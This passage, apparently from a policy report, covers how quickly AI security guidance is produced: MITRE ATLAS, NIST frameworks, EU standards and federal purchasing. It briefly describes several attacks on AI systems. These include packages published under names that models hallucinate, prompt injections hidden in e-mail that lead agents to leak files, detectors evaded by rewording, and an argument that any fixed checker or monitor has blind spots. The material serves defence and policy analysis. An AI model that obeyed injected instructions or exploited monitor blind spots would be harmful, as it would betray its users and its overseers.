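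Analysts next work out what the attacker did, in order, and match each step to a technique in the catalogue, though sometimes none fits. The case studies MITRE examined in 2024 led to four new techniques, including "publish hallucinated entities". AI models sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist. An attacker using this technique publishes malicious software under the invented name and waits for people to download it.

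Each technique also needs a label for the strength of the evidence. MITRE introduced these labels in September 2025. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" means it has worked in a realistic exercise, and "realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident. In the July 2026 data, for example, collecting a victim's public AI models and datasets is "realized", but studying its technical blogs to plan an attack is only "feasible". After a final check that the material is fit for the public, MITRE releases it with the next update.

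Colter and colleagues explain that some case studies come from realistic "red team" exercises, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission. Readers who want to know what criminals are doing therefore need to filter for realized techniques.

### Who pays for the work

Most of this recent growth came through Secure AI, a project at MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense. *Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense* (Sundar, 2025) describes the Center as a privately funded nonprofit that shares its research freely. Its member companies pay for projects and contribute their own knowledge. By contrast, the two AI centres that NIST funds at MITRE are publicly funded.

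The project began in 2024 with the support of 16 members. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) thank 16 organisations in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, though not all are the same ones. Five are banks: Citigroup, JPMorganChase, Lloyds, National Australia Bank and Standard Chartered. The others include Microsoft, Siemens, Verizon Business, the hospital company HCA Healthcare, and security companies such as CrowdStrike and Fortinet.

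The companies working with MITRE on ATLAS are a better mix than those behind NIST's zero trust guide. They include banks, which are large targets and mostly buy security products rather than sell them, and so have good reason to want an accurate catalogue. But the list includes no power or water company and, apart from Microsoft, none of the leading American developers of advanced AI.

By May 2026 the project had helped add or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, over ten mitigations and over 20 case studies. MITRE had added a filter to its website so users could sort techniques by strength of evidence, and had produced its first "rapid response report" on an emerging incident. It had also started work on emulation, which means imitating an attack on one's own system to test its defences. The first scenarios were prompt injections against a company's chatbot. MITRE planned to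 release the code and connect it to its CALDERA tool.

### How quickly ATLAS changes

MITRE's updates page lists three updates from June to December 2021, three in 2022, four in 2023 and three in 2024. The longest gap was seven months, from March to October 2024. MITRE published at least six updates in 2025 and has since moved to monthly releases. A quantity that doubles every nine months grows by about 70% in seven months, but by only 8% in one month.

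Frequent releases do not help much if incidents take a long time to reach the catalogue. The Shanghai prosecutors posted a notice about the tax fraud in January 2021, and Biometric Update's *Hackers spoofed biometric authentication videos to steal millions in China* and reports in other outlets covered the case in March. Judging by its number, the entry was in ATLAS by the June launch, about three months after the press reports. MITRE's threat matrix already had an earlier version, contributed by someone at Ant/Alibaba Group, that described the method but named no victim and gave no source. However, the fraud had started in 2018, so the technique had been in use for about three years when ATLAS opened.

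The ShadowRay case took longer. Ray is software that spreads AI work across many computers. Its developers fixed several newly found flaws in late 2023, but people disputed whether one remaining problem, a missing check on who could run jobs, was a flaw or a feature, so security scans left it out. Attackers exploited it for seven months to steal data and computing power, at an estimated cost to users of almost $1 billion. MITRE announced its case study on 30 September 2024, roughly ten months after the developers' fixes. The delay is shorter if measured from when the attacks came to light, which was later than the discovery of the flaws.

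The rapid response reports are meant to shorten such delays. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) announced an analysis of several incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act without continuous human oversight. The analysis identified techniques attackers relied on repeatedly, which defenders could block first. The announcement does not date the incidents, so it is hard to tell how much time MITRE saved.

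Three cases are too few for a meaningful average, but the two delays that can be measured were only months long. The zero trust guide took far longer, largely because a case study only has to explain how something failed.

### What a catalogue of attacks can miss

MITRE adds most criminal methods to ATLAS after they have harmed someone. The ShadowRay entry appeared after seven months of attacks, too late to help the victims. MITRE's best answer is to list "feasible" and "demonstrated" techniques as well, so that defenders can learn about them before a criminal tries them. This works when researchers think of an attack first, but it also leaves defenders with a long list of possible attacks, and the evidence labels are only a rough guide to where to start.

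Reporting is a bigger problem, because a company that keeps quiet about an attack avoids embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit. The number of case studies is therefore a poor measure of how common an attack is. Suppose criminals carry out 1,000 attacks on chatbots, of which companies report one in 200, and 20 attacks on training data, of which companies report half. The catalogue would then contain five attacks on chatbots and ten on training data, even though attacks on chatbots were 50 times as common.

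MITRE uses AI Incident Sharing to address this problem. Companies can report incidents anonymously, which makes reporting less embarrassing, and members receive other companies' data in return for their own. The scheme cannot help with attacks that the victim never notices, and a company can still withhold an incident it considers too sensitive.

Some contributors also sell protection against the attacks they describe. Zenity, which helped write the techniques on agents, promotes ATLAS on its website in *MITRE ATLAS AI Security*. In 2024 the AI security company HiddenLayer contributed an example in which its researchers hid malware inside an image-recognition model. These attacks are real, and the companies that specialise in them probably know the most about them. But as with the zero trust guide, problems that no product solves, such as an employee giving a chatbot access to too many files,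 may get less attention.

MITRE has some protection against this. Its entries describe what attackers do without recommending products, the evidence labels make it harder to present a laboratory demonstration as widespread crime, and the data are open for anyone to check. In February 2026 MITRE also created an independent advisory council to protect the integrity of ATT&CK. A similar council for ATLAS would be useful, particularly if it included people from utilities and hospitals.

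Users can also mistake coverage for protection. Security teams often colour in the matrix square for each technique they can detect. A mostly green chart looks reassuring, but it doesn't show how reliably the team detects each technique. A team might colour in "prompt injection" because its software catches one well-known phrase, even though an attacker could get through by rewording it.

MITRE's own researchers have made this point about ATT&CK. In one case study, they examined 144 ready-made detection rules for Windows and found that matching rules to techniques does not show how deep or good the detection is. In another, on the Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon, they found that high coverage can hide gaps. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Secure AI* page links to a method called Summiting the Pyramid, which measures the quality of detection. Emulation is the most direct remedy,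 because a company that attacks its own chatbot finds out whether the techniques marked green are really covered. By May 2026, though, emulation had covered only a few scenarios for AI systems.

### The 2015 information-sharing law

A company's lawyers may object to reporting an attack even when its engineers want to. Congress addressed this problem with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from some legal claims, including antitrust claims, when they share signs of a cyberattack with the government or one another. The Act also exempts what they share from public-records requests, and companies do not lose the confidentiality of legal advice by sharing, as Inside Privacy explains in *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*.

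AI Incident Sharing needs this kind of cooperation among competitors. Without the law, a bank could still send MITRE a report, but its lawyers would have more to worry about. They would also have to decide whether the details of an AI incident fall under definitions that Congress wrote in 2015. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that the definitions arguably cover much of what AI requires. He still wanted Congress to add others, such as one for distillation attacks, in which someone queries a model many times to train a copy of it.

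The law's original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025, and it has since depended on short extensions. It lapsed during a government shutdown, and Congress revived it in November until 30 January 2026. President Trump signed the next extension on 3 February, four days late, but it applied retroactively, according to Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. A third extension moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*.

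Senator Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the Senate homeland security committee, is the main obstacle to a longer renewal. He wants it to ban the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. The Trump administration and many members of both parties favour renewal without that condition. On 1 November, 35 business groups asked Congress to put a ten-year extension into the annual defence bill, arguing that AI has shortened the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack. The House version of the bill included the extension but the Senate version did not (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*).

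On 8 December, three days before the deadline, the House introduced a bill that would fund the government until 19 March and briefly extend the law again. In *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*, Matishak (2026) expects Senator Maggie Hassan to take over Paul's committee when the Democrats gain control of the Senate in 2027. She has already co-sponsored a ten-year renewal.

The damage so far seems modest. Daniel had not seen "too much change" in how much companies share, but thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. That would hurt ATLAS more than an established network, because ATLAS still needs to recruit the companies and utilities that see attacks on AI first. He preferred a medium-term renewal of the existing law, to give Congress time to update it for AI. Extending the law unchanged for ten years would give companies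 more certainty, but could leave them with its 2015 definitions until the mid-2030s.

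## The case for faster standards, and how NIST has tried to speed them up

MITRE can update ATLAS every month because an entry only records what attackers did. A standard sets out what companies should do in response, so more people want a say in the text, and agreement often takes years. Supporters of faster standards argue that companies will not wait that long. They expect companies to build products however suits them and smaller firms to copy the largest ones, leaving standards bodies that finish late able to do little except approve what is already in use.

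### What companies do in the meantime

AI agents are a recent example. An agent needs software to connect it to each tool it uses, such as e-mail or a database. Connecting ten models to 100 tools takes 1,000 connectors if every pair needs its own, but only 110 if they all share one protocol. Anthropic published such a protocol, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in 2024, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted it. In 2025 Google published Agent-to-Agent (A2A), a protocol that lets agents communicate with each other, and more than 50 partners contributed to it.

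*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) warns that when formal standards arrive late, market leaders may already have set de facto standards, and companies that have built on these resist changing. Google's charitable arm paid for the study, although this warning is unflattering to Google.

MCP also launched with a security gap, because its first version had no standard way to check whether an agent had permission to use a tool. The developers added one in March 2025, about four months later. A public standard might have included this check from the start, but no formal standards body could have corrected the omission in four months. Anthropic and Google have since handed their protocols to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software, so neither company now controls its protocol alone, though both protocols still build on the companies' original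 designs.

The argument for speed is strongest for protocols like these, because everyone has to use the same one and switching later is expensive. It is weaker for a practice such as logging what an agent does, because a company can start at any time, whatever its competitors do.

### Where the time goes

To make a formal international standard, a standards body authorises a project and sets up a working group to write a draft. The public reviews the draft, then the body's members vote on it. This usually takes 24 to 36 months at ISO and IEC, which publish international computing standards together, and 18 to 48 months at the engineers' association IEEE, according to *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025). But the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout,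 Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). At that rate it would grow 64-fold during a 24-month project and 512-fold during a 36-month one.

Rajbahadur and colleagues used a process that is supposed to be faster, where volunteers develop a specification in the open and then submit it to a formal standards body. Their specification is for an AI "bill of materials", a machine-readable list of the models and datasets in a product. A company can use the list to check whether its products contain a model that has turned out to be unsafe.

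The group formed in 2021, chose most of the contents in 2022, released a draft for public review in May 2023 and published the final version in April 2024. This took about three years, no faster than ISO and IEC, and the group was still preparing its formal submission to ISO in 2025. One difficulty was irregular attendance, as only 20 of the 92 participants attended more than six of the 82 meetings. The technology also changed during the public review, as companies rapidly adopted large general-purpose models from mid-2023. The authors now want to add agents and prompts to the list "urgently".

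NIST can publish its own guidance without an international vote, but the process can still be slow. In February 2024 it announced an update to its Privacy Framework, a voluntary guide to managing the risks of handling personal data. It released a draft on 14 April 2025 (Jones Day, *NIST Updates Its Privacy Framework to Address AI*, 2025) and took comments until 13 June. According to MeriTalk, an official called the update "modest but significant" in NIST's press release on the draft. NIST released the final version on 8 December 2026, 34 months after the announcement (NIST, 2026).

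The AI Risk Management Framework was a bigger task because NIST had to write it from scratch. Congress ordered it in a January 2021 law and gave NIST two years. NIST published a first draft in March 2022 and a second on 18 August (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NIST Releases Second Draft of AI Risk Management Framework*, 2022). Comments closed on 29 September and a workshop followed in October (Mitchell, *NIST releases latest draft of risk management framework for artificial intelligence*, 2022). NIST issued version 1.0 on time in January 2023.

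| Document | Work began | First full draft for the public | Final version | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | January 2021 | March 2022 | January 2023 | 24 months |
| Privacy Framework 1.1 | February 2024 | April 2025 | December 2026 | 34 months |
| AI bill of materials | 2021 | May 2023 | April 2024 | about 3 years |

Public comment took up little of this time. For the Privacy Framework it lasted 60 days, about 6% of the total. NIST took 14 months to produce a first draft of each framework, and another 18 months after comments closed to finish the privacy update. It spent some of those 18 months considering the comments, so consultation took more than 60 days overall, but shortening the comment period would have saved a few weeks at most.

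The new framework also took less time than the modest update. The deadline from Congress is a plausible reason, though two documents are not much evidence. If deadlines help, Congress could speed up NIST's work without removing any stages.

NIST's work on AI incidents gives a better idea of what happens before a first draft. The White House's AI Action Plan called for work on incident response in July 2025. NIST held a workshop with more than 400 participants on 14 May 2026 and announced the report of it on 2 November. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists an update to NIST's existing guidelines on responding to cyberattacks as future work. Almost 16 months after the Action Plan, NIST knew what people wanted but had not yet changed the advice a company would follow during an incident.

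### The AI Risk Management Framework and its successor

The AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary guide for organisations that develop or use AI. It has four functions. "Govern" means setting the rules and deciding who is responsible for risks. "Map" means working out what the system is for and whom it could harm, "measure" means testing and tracking those risks, and "manage" means dealing with them in order of priority. A hospital that buys a model to sort patients' messages might put a doctor in charge of it, list the ways it could miss an emergency, test how often it does, and keep a nurse checking the urgent cases.

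NIST intended the framework to be a "living document" that it would readily update. It added a companion profile on generative AI in July 2024, but did not revise the main text for nearly four years. On 9 December, NIST (2026) published a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. Its title uses the government's new term. The draft keeps the four functions, so organisations that built their work around them don't need to start again.

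Version 1.0 took 10 months from first draft to final text, and the privacy update took 20. If version 2.0 falls within that range, it will be ready between October 2027 and August 2028. Until then, the official text will be the one NIST finished before companies had widely adopted AI agents.

It is still useful. The hospital would still need somebody in charge and a test for missed emergencies if it replaced its model with an agent. General management advice can stay useful for a long time. In October, NIST (2026) released a draft revision of a 2006 security handbook for executives. A director who followed the old version would still have planned for emergencies and trained the staff, though 20 years is too long to wait for a revision. But a company can't learn from either text which permissions to give a particular agent.

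### The European Union's postponement

A late American guideline has no legal consequences, because nobody has to follow it, but a late standard in the European Union can hold up a law. The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" AI, such as systems that help decide who gets a job, but leaves the technical detail to standards from two private European bodies, CEN and CENELEC. Following these standards is voluntary, but a company that does so is legally presumed to comply with the duties they cover. Without them, each company has to work out for itself what the Act requires, and risks a fine if it gets this wrong.

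In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by April 2025, but they missed that date. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk AI. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved the duties for most uses listed in the Act from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028.

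Late standards were a major reason for this, and the Commission named them first. It also cited missing guidance and delays by some member states in setting up enforcement authorities. There was political pressure too. In July 2025, dozens of large European companies had asked for a two-year pause, partly because they feared losing ground to foreign competitors, and the Commission was trying to simplify EU regulation in general.

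The best evidence that standards mattered comes from the parts of the Act that did not need them, which began on time. The EU's bans on certain uses of AI took effect in February 2025. Duties for developers of general-purpose models followed in August 2025, with the help of a code of practice that independent experts had written in under a year. The code was more than two months late, but the experts didn't have to take it through a formal standards committee. The comparison is imperfect, since the high-risk duties cover many more companies and products, and a simpler law might have started on time in any case.

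The Commission first suggested tying the new start dates to when the standards were ready, with a final deadline. The amendment sets fixed dates instead. That gives companies certainty, but if the standards are late again, the EU will have to choose between enforcing the law without them and postponing it a second time.

### Zero drafts

NIST's most direct attempt to shorten the formal process is its "zero drafts" pilot, launched in March 2025. A standards committee normally starts with a proposal and writes most of the text itself, but NIST wants to give it a nearly complete draft. *NIST Launches Pilot Project to Propel AI Innovation* (2025), published by ANSI, the institute that coordinates private standards work in the United States, describes the steps. NIST publishes a short paper on the direction of a standard, collects comments, writes a draft, revises it after more comments, and submits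 it to a standards body as a proposal.

The standards body still reviews the text and votes on it, so the time saved has to come from drafting. NIST limits the project to topics with an established scientific basis, which should leave the committee fewer basic disagreements to settle. It also hopes to involve more people, since a university researcher or a small company may have an afternoon to comment on a draft but not the time or money for two years of committee meetings.

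The pilot has covered two of the four topics NIST first offered: public documentation of AI models and datasets, and how to test and evaluate AI systems. NIST chose them after asking for outside opinions, and adjusted them to avoid duplicating standards bodies' existing work. For testing, it has published only an outline.

NIST published the first full zero draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), in July 2026. It lists what a developer should or could disclose about a model or dataset. Comments closed on 16 September, and NIST planned further rounds before submitting a final draft, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026).

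So NIST took 16 months to get from the launch to a first draft, two months longer than for either of its frameworks. If it hands over the text in January 2027, and this halves the shortest ISO/IEC timetable from 24 months to 12, the standard would appear in January 2028. That would be 34 months after the launch, which is within the usual range for a project that starts from nothing. Part of the delay must come from setting up a new process, and later drafts may be quicker. In slides about the pilot, Dunietz still presents it as a way to speed up standards as well as broaden them, but so far there is better evidence that it broadens them.

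### Building on existing documents

NIST can also save time by adapting guidance that organisations already use. Its publication SP 800-53 is a catalogue of more than 1,000 security and privacy controls, or safeguards, such as limiting who can open a file. Federal agencies have to choose their safeguards from it, and many of their contractors know it well. An overlay is a version of this catalogue for one kind of system. It selects the relevant controls, adjusts them and adds advice where needed.

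In August 2025 NIST proposed a series of overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and the work of AI developers. One existing control, for example, requires that each user has only the access needed for the job. An overlay could apply this control to an agent that summarises e-mail, which should be able to read messages but not send them. This would make it much harder for an attacker to use a hidden instruction to get the agent to e-mail confidential files.

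Overlays save time mostly after publication, because agencies already have staff, contracts and auditors set up for SP 800-53 and don't need to learn a new system. NIST can also finish one overlay while still working on another. But SP 800-53 was written mostly for ordinary software, which treats instructions and data separately. A language model processes both as text and can confuse them. Access controls limit the damage but don't prevent the confusion, so overlays will work better for permissions than for the model's own behaviour.

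The Cyber AI Profile applies the same idea more generally. It adapts NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a list of security goals that many companies follow voluntarily, to all three meanings of AI security: protecting AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. The profile ranks the framework's goals by priority for each of the three. Under the profile, a company's equipment list now also includes its AI models and agents. NIST published a preliminary draft in December 2025 so that people could comment before it settled the details.

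However, building on an existing framework does not guarantee speed. The NCCoE has been writing a profile of the same framework for chipmakers. It published the first draft in February 2025, and NIST (2026) announced a second on 2 December, 22 months later. The changes included removing some tables and making it clearer that the profile is voluntary. The second version is still a discussion draft, and the team plans working sessions to settle the remaining issues.

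NIST has tried to get involved in standards for AI agents before companies settle on their own practices. Its centre for advanced AI, then called CAISI, launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The initiative supports industry-led standards and American participation in international bodies, works with the developers of open protocols, and pays for research on agents' security and identity. Its early output was mainly questions. CAISI asked the public how to secure agents, and the NCCoE published a concept paper on how an agent should prove its identity and permissions.

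This is a sensible response to the example of MCP. If NIST persuades a protocol's developers to add a permission check, every company that installs the next version gets it without a separate standard. The disadvantage is that NIST has to accept much of the companies' design. It can improve a popular protocol this way but has little chance of replacing one.

### The June 2026 proof

These methods all aim to produce guidance sooner. A mathematical proof that NIST (2026) announced on 9 June instead addresses whether any fixed set of defences could be enough. The proof extends the logician Kurt Gödel's reasoning to AI, and NIST uses it to support a security model in which organisations continuously monitor and update their AI systems.

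Gödel showed in 1931 that if a consistent set of mathematical rules is powerful enough to describe ordinary arithmetic, and a mechanical procedure can list the rules, then some true statements about arithmetic do not follow from the rules. Adding one of these statements as a new rule still leaves other true statements that do not follow from the larger set.

Computer scientists have long made a similar argument about software. Suppose a company has a checker, *C*, that correctly labels every program "safe" or "harmful". An attacker writes a program, *D*, that runs *C* on *D*'s own code. *D* then deletes the user's files if *C* labels it "safe" and does nothing if *C* labels it "harmful". *C* is wrong in both cases, so a perfect checker cannot exist. The company can add a rule that recognises *D*, but the attacker can then write a new program against the improved checker.

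This textbook argument applies only if the checker is fixed before the attacker writes *D*, judges every possible program, and always answers without making either kind of mistake. The attacker's program must also be able to run the checker. The company can escape the argument by relaxing any one of these conditions. For example, it could let the checker answer "unsure" and block those programs, or it could limit an agent to ten harmless actions and prove that none of them deletes a file.

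A company should therefore not expect one round of testing to secure a general-purpose system for good, which supports NIST's advice to keep monitoring and updating. An imperfect checker can still be very useful if it is wrong only once in a billion cases, so most attacks may still fail. But monitoring may not be enough, because at any given moment the monitoring software is also a fixed program with blind spots.

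The argument also doesn't establish how often standards should be updated, which depends on how fast attackers work. Suppose an attacker needs ten days to find a new gap after the company closes the last one. If each repair takes 30 days, the system is exposed for 30 of every 40 days, or 75% of the time. Cutting the repair time to two days would reduce that to two of every 12 days, or about 17%. Faster repairs would therefore help a great deal, but a faster standard would help only if it led companies to make them.

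### Stable principles and changing annexes

Detailed AI standards date quickly, as the AI bill of materials did, while general ones last longer but give less help. NIST's planned draft on testing leans towards the general, since it will offer a framework for organising tests without focusing on specific methods.

The usual proposal is to put principles in a stable main text and details in annexes that change often. For example, the main text might limit agents to the permissions they need, and an annex might list the settings for each current protocol. In *Position*, Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) make a similar proposal for standards made of separate modules, each with its own version number. They want AI products to carry a machine-readable label on bias, energy use and the origin of data, with a small core that stays the same.

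The bill of materials already works partly this way. It has 36 fields, chosen from 103 candidates, and only 11 are compulsory, because companies had objected to earlier drafts that asked for information they did not have. Fields for agents can now be added without discarding the rest. This structure makes revision easier but does not ensure that it happens, and an update is still urgently needed.

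NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI, which unlike ATLAS draws heavily on academic research, shows the same problem. NIST labels each edition with a year, which suggests regular updates. It published the 2023 edition in January 2024 and the 2025 edition in March 2025. NIST (2026) released the draft of the 2026 edition, which focuses on agents, on 9 November and gave the public until 18 December to comment. The final 2025 and 2026 editions will therefore be at least 20 months apart, which is faster than the main risk framework but far slower than ATLAS.

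Frequent changes also create work for the people who follow a standard. If a contract refers to a fixed version of an annex, the supplier can keep using outdated settings. If it refers to the latest version, the supplier agrees to requirements that nobody has written yet. A transition period of, say, 90 days would help. Large companies would still find it easier to keep up, because they can pay somebody to track every change and argue about the next one. Wasi and colleagues warn that established companies can capture standards and use them to keep smaller competitors out, and recommend open procedures and cheap ways to comply.

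Private organisations could maintain the annexes instead. Trout and colleagues want such organisations to write detailed standards for agents, which insurers would use to decide whom to cover and governments could recognise in their own guidance. They cite the precedent of Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity. An insurer pays when a customer's agent causes an insured loss, so it has a financial reason to drop advice that no longer works. But insurers have little reason to care about harm that no policy covers, such as a foreign government's theft of research with military uses, so NIST would still have to write the annexes for those risks. The proposal would also benefit Trout's employer, an AI insurance company.

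## The case for faster purchasing and research funding

Even an up-to-date standard does little for an agency that can't yet buy a product that follows it. A federal agency that wants a new AI security tool has to ask for the money, run a competition, resolve any objections from losing bidders and approve the system's security. Supporters of faster purchasing argue that by then the government will own a tool designed for attacks from several years earlier.

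Both parties have made this complaint. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, noted in 2025 testimony that the Biden administration, in its 2022 defence strategy, and President Trump, in an April 2025 executive order, both treated existing ways of buying as too slow. GAO thought the Pentagon's attempts to save time had so far addressed symptoms rather than causes.

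### From a need to a working tool

Suppose a defence agency wants an AI tool to find flaws in its own software before attackers do. The Pentagon starts planning each year's spending about two years ahead. The White House budget office reviews the plan, and the president sends it to Congress around February for a fiscal year that starts in October. Congress often passes the budget late, and agencies generally can't start new programmes under stopgap funding, such as that in force in early December 2026.

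The Constitution lets the government spend only what Congress has approved, and the budget process protects that control. But the process suits AI badly, because an agency has to describe a tool in late 2026 to be able to pay for it in late 2028.

Once the agency has the money, it publishes a solicitation describing what it needs and on what terms. Officials compare the proposals, negotiate and sign a contract. GAO's *Defense Contracts* (2024) reports that, for defence contracts worth $50 million or more, the median time from solicitation to award rose from 185 days in fiscal year 2019 to 255 days in 2022. For awards between $250,000 and $50 million, it fell from 36 days to 29. The median for smaller awards is low partly because they include orders under existing contracts, and neither figure covers the planning before the solicitation. The rules for this process are meant to promote competition,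 give small businesses a chance and let outsiders see how the government chose.

A losing bidder can then protest to GAO, and the protest normally stops the work until GAO rules. GAO decided every protest within 100 days in fiscal year 2025 (GAO, 2025). The right to protest helps keep officials honest, since the companies most likely to notice an unfair decision have a reason to challenge it.

Critics' claim that many protests are frivolous is hard to reconcile with how often protesters succeed, even though an agency may sometimes give way just to avoid a fight. The 2026 defence authorisation act includes a "loser pays" provision that would penalise some unsuccessful protesters. Companies filed 1,688 cases in fiscal year 2025, 6% fewer than the year before, according to figures reproduced by Mondaq, a legal news site. GAO upheld only 53 of the 380 it decided on the merits (14%), but protesters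 got some relief in 52% of cases, mostly because the agency agreed to change something before GAO ruled. *Bid protest system working as intended, GAO data shows* (2025), a Washington Technology article by three lawyers at Covington & Burling, also argues that the critics are wrong, though the firm advises contractors.

The last hurdle is the authority to operate, a senior official's formal decision to accept the security risk of using a system. Before that decision, staff describe the system and choose and install safeguards from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, and an assessor tests whether the safeguards work. The official who signs is personally answerable for the decision.

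Many AI tools run in a supplier's data centre, so they also need approval from FedRAMP, a programme at the General Services Administration (GSA). FedRAMP lets agencies reuse one security assessment of a cloud service instead of each doing its own, though the Pentagon adds requirements for its own systems. According to GSA (2025), the average authorisation took more than a year in mid-2024 and about five weeks in August 2025.

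| Step | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | none, if the agency already has the money | about 24 months |
| Solicitation to award | 29 days | 255 days |
| Protest | none | 100 days |
| Cloud security approval | 5 weeks | 12 months |
| Total | about 2 months | about 4 years |

A quantity that doubles every nine months grows by less than 20% in two months but about fortyfold in four years. Few purchases will take exactly two months or four years, because some steps can overlap, while planning the purchase, preparing for the security review and installing the tool take extra time.

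The budget process takes up the largest part of the time in the slow case, and an even larger share for small purchases. A tool that costs $1 million, attracts no protest and passes its security review in five weeks still takes about 26 months if the agency has to start with a new budget request. Faster contracting would hardly shorten that, but it helps much more when Congress has already provided money for a broad purpose, such as cybersecurity, and the agency can decide later what to buy.

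### Other transactions

An other transaction is a federal agreement exempt from most ordinary purchasing rules. The agency and the company negotiate the terms instead of starting from standard clauses. This can attract companies that have never worked for the Pentagon and don't have the special accounting systems that its ordinary contracts may require. If a company wins a competition to build a prototype and the prototype works, the Pentagon can order more without a second competition.

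Agencies often combine this with a commercial solutions opening, in which the agency publishes a problem rather than a detailed specification and companies send in short pitches. The agency then asks only the most promising companies for full proposals. This helps with AI because officials don't have to know in advance which kind of product would work.

The Pentagon's spending through other transactions grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to over $18 billion in 2024, according to GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025). Officials generally told GAO that these agreements save time. One programme heard companies' proposals in person and saved about three months. Another official said proposals arrive one to two months after a solicitation, compared with three to six months for an ordinary contract.

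But awards still took between one and 16 months, and the Pentagon's own guide calls it a myth that other transactions are always faster. Negotiations can take a long time if every clause is open to change. GAO also relied mainly on officials' accounts of 18 weapon systems, which it did not choose as a representative sample. A fair test would compare similar purchases made with and without other transactions.

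In March 2025 the defence secretary told the Pentagon to use other transactions by default for programmes on its special route for buying software. Nine months later, GovWin IQ's *An Update on Defense Other Transaction Authority and Commercial Solutions Opening Use* (2025), a market analysis for contractors, found "no real increase" in the use of such methods. A shortage of experienced staff may be one reason. Officials in one part of the Pentagon told GAO they had turned down some requests for production agreements because they had too few people who could write them.

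### Shorter rules and the memo on buying AI

The Federal Acquisition Regulation governs most of the purchases that don't use these special agreements. In April 2025 Trump ordered officials to cut it down to provisions that are required by statute or otherwise essential. They rewrote it part by part and let agencies start using the new text before the formal rule-making was complete. Reducing the number of compulsory steps is meant to let contracting officers choose a shorter route for simple purchases.

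The rewrite can't remove the budget process or the right to protest, because both come from Congress. Its effect on award times is also unclear, since GAO's median award times only run through fiscal year 2022. GAO reports that the Pentagon agreed in 2024 to review its award times every quarter, so officials should be able to compare them before and after the rewrite.

The Pentagon announced a broader overhaul of its purchasing in November 2025, aiming to give buyers as much flexibility as possible. GAO found in its 2026 assessment of weapon programmes that the department still had not fully adopted the practices of leading companies, which develop products in small steps and spend more only once each step works. This step-by-step approach suits AI tools because an agency can stop paying for one that has become outdated.

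The White House memo on buying AI, M-25-22, also dates from April 2025. It applies to solicitations issued from about October 2025 but not to national security systems. It tells agencies to make sure they can move their data and models to another supplier, and to keep companies from training commercial models on non-public government data without permission. GSA is to collect guidance and useful contract language so that agencies don't each have to write their own.

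Shared contract language should save time, but some of the memo's other requirements may make a first purchase slightly slower. An agency has to negotiate its right to leave a supplier before it knows whether it will want to. But when a competitor later releases a better model, the agency can switch without rebuilding the systems around the old one.

### FedRAMP 20x

Under FedRAMP's older process, a cloud company writes long explanations of how it meets each security control. FedRAMP 20x, announced in March 2025, replaces much of this writing with "key security indicators" that software can check. For example, a company might supply data showing which accounts use two-step login, rather than describe its policy on it. Knox Systems (2026), which sells services to companies seeking approval, counts 56 indicators for low-risk services and 61 for moderate-risk ones.

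This is one of the reformers' best examples, because the process could become both faster and safer. A written assessment describes a service on the day of the audit, while an automated check can run every day and catch a setting that somebody changed the night before.

The early results are promising but small. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* reports that 26 companies sent complete applications between May and August 2025, and that the first approvals came in late July, less than four months after the programme's launch. Staff still have to review the automated evidence, and they finished only 13 reviews during that phase because demand was higher than they expected and a government shutdown interrupted the work.

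The next phase, which gave priority to some AI services, ran from 18 November 2025 to the end of March 2026 and drew 14 qualifying applications (FedRAMP, 2026). FedRAMP's official timeline for the programme lists eight initial approvals from this phase and 12 from the one before. A third phase began in April. Secureframe, another company that sells compliance services, now describes 20x as a formal route to approval rather than a pilot, and Knox Systems expects the new rules to become compulsory for everyone on 1 January 2027.

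Most of the improvement in FedRAMP's authorisation times came from clearing the backlog in its old process. GSA misleadingly credited the 20x pilot with cutting authorisations to about five weeks. Twelve days earlier, FedRAMP (2025) had given "under five weeks" as the typical time its staff took to review authorisations in the older agency queue, which leaves out the time a company spends preparing. The pilot can account for only about 12 of the 144 authorisations FedRAMP completed in fiscal year 2025. FedRAMP's experience suggests that an agency can save a lot of time without new technology.

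Opponents worry that automated checks make reviews less thorough. An automated check can confirm that a company has turned on its activity logs, but not that anyone reads them. General cloud checks also reveal little about weaknesses specific to AI. A service may protect every account and still run a model that follows instructions hidden in an e-mail. NIST's planned control overlays for AI could fill part of this gap, though an agency would still need to test the tool for its intended use.

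### The Pentagon's 30-day aim

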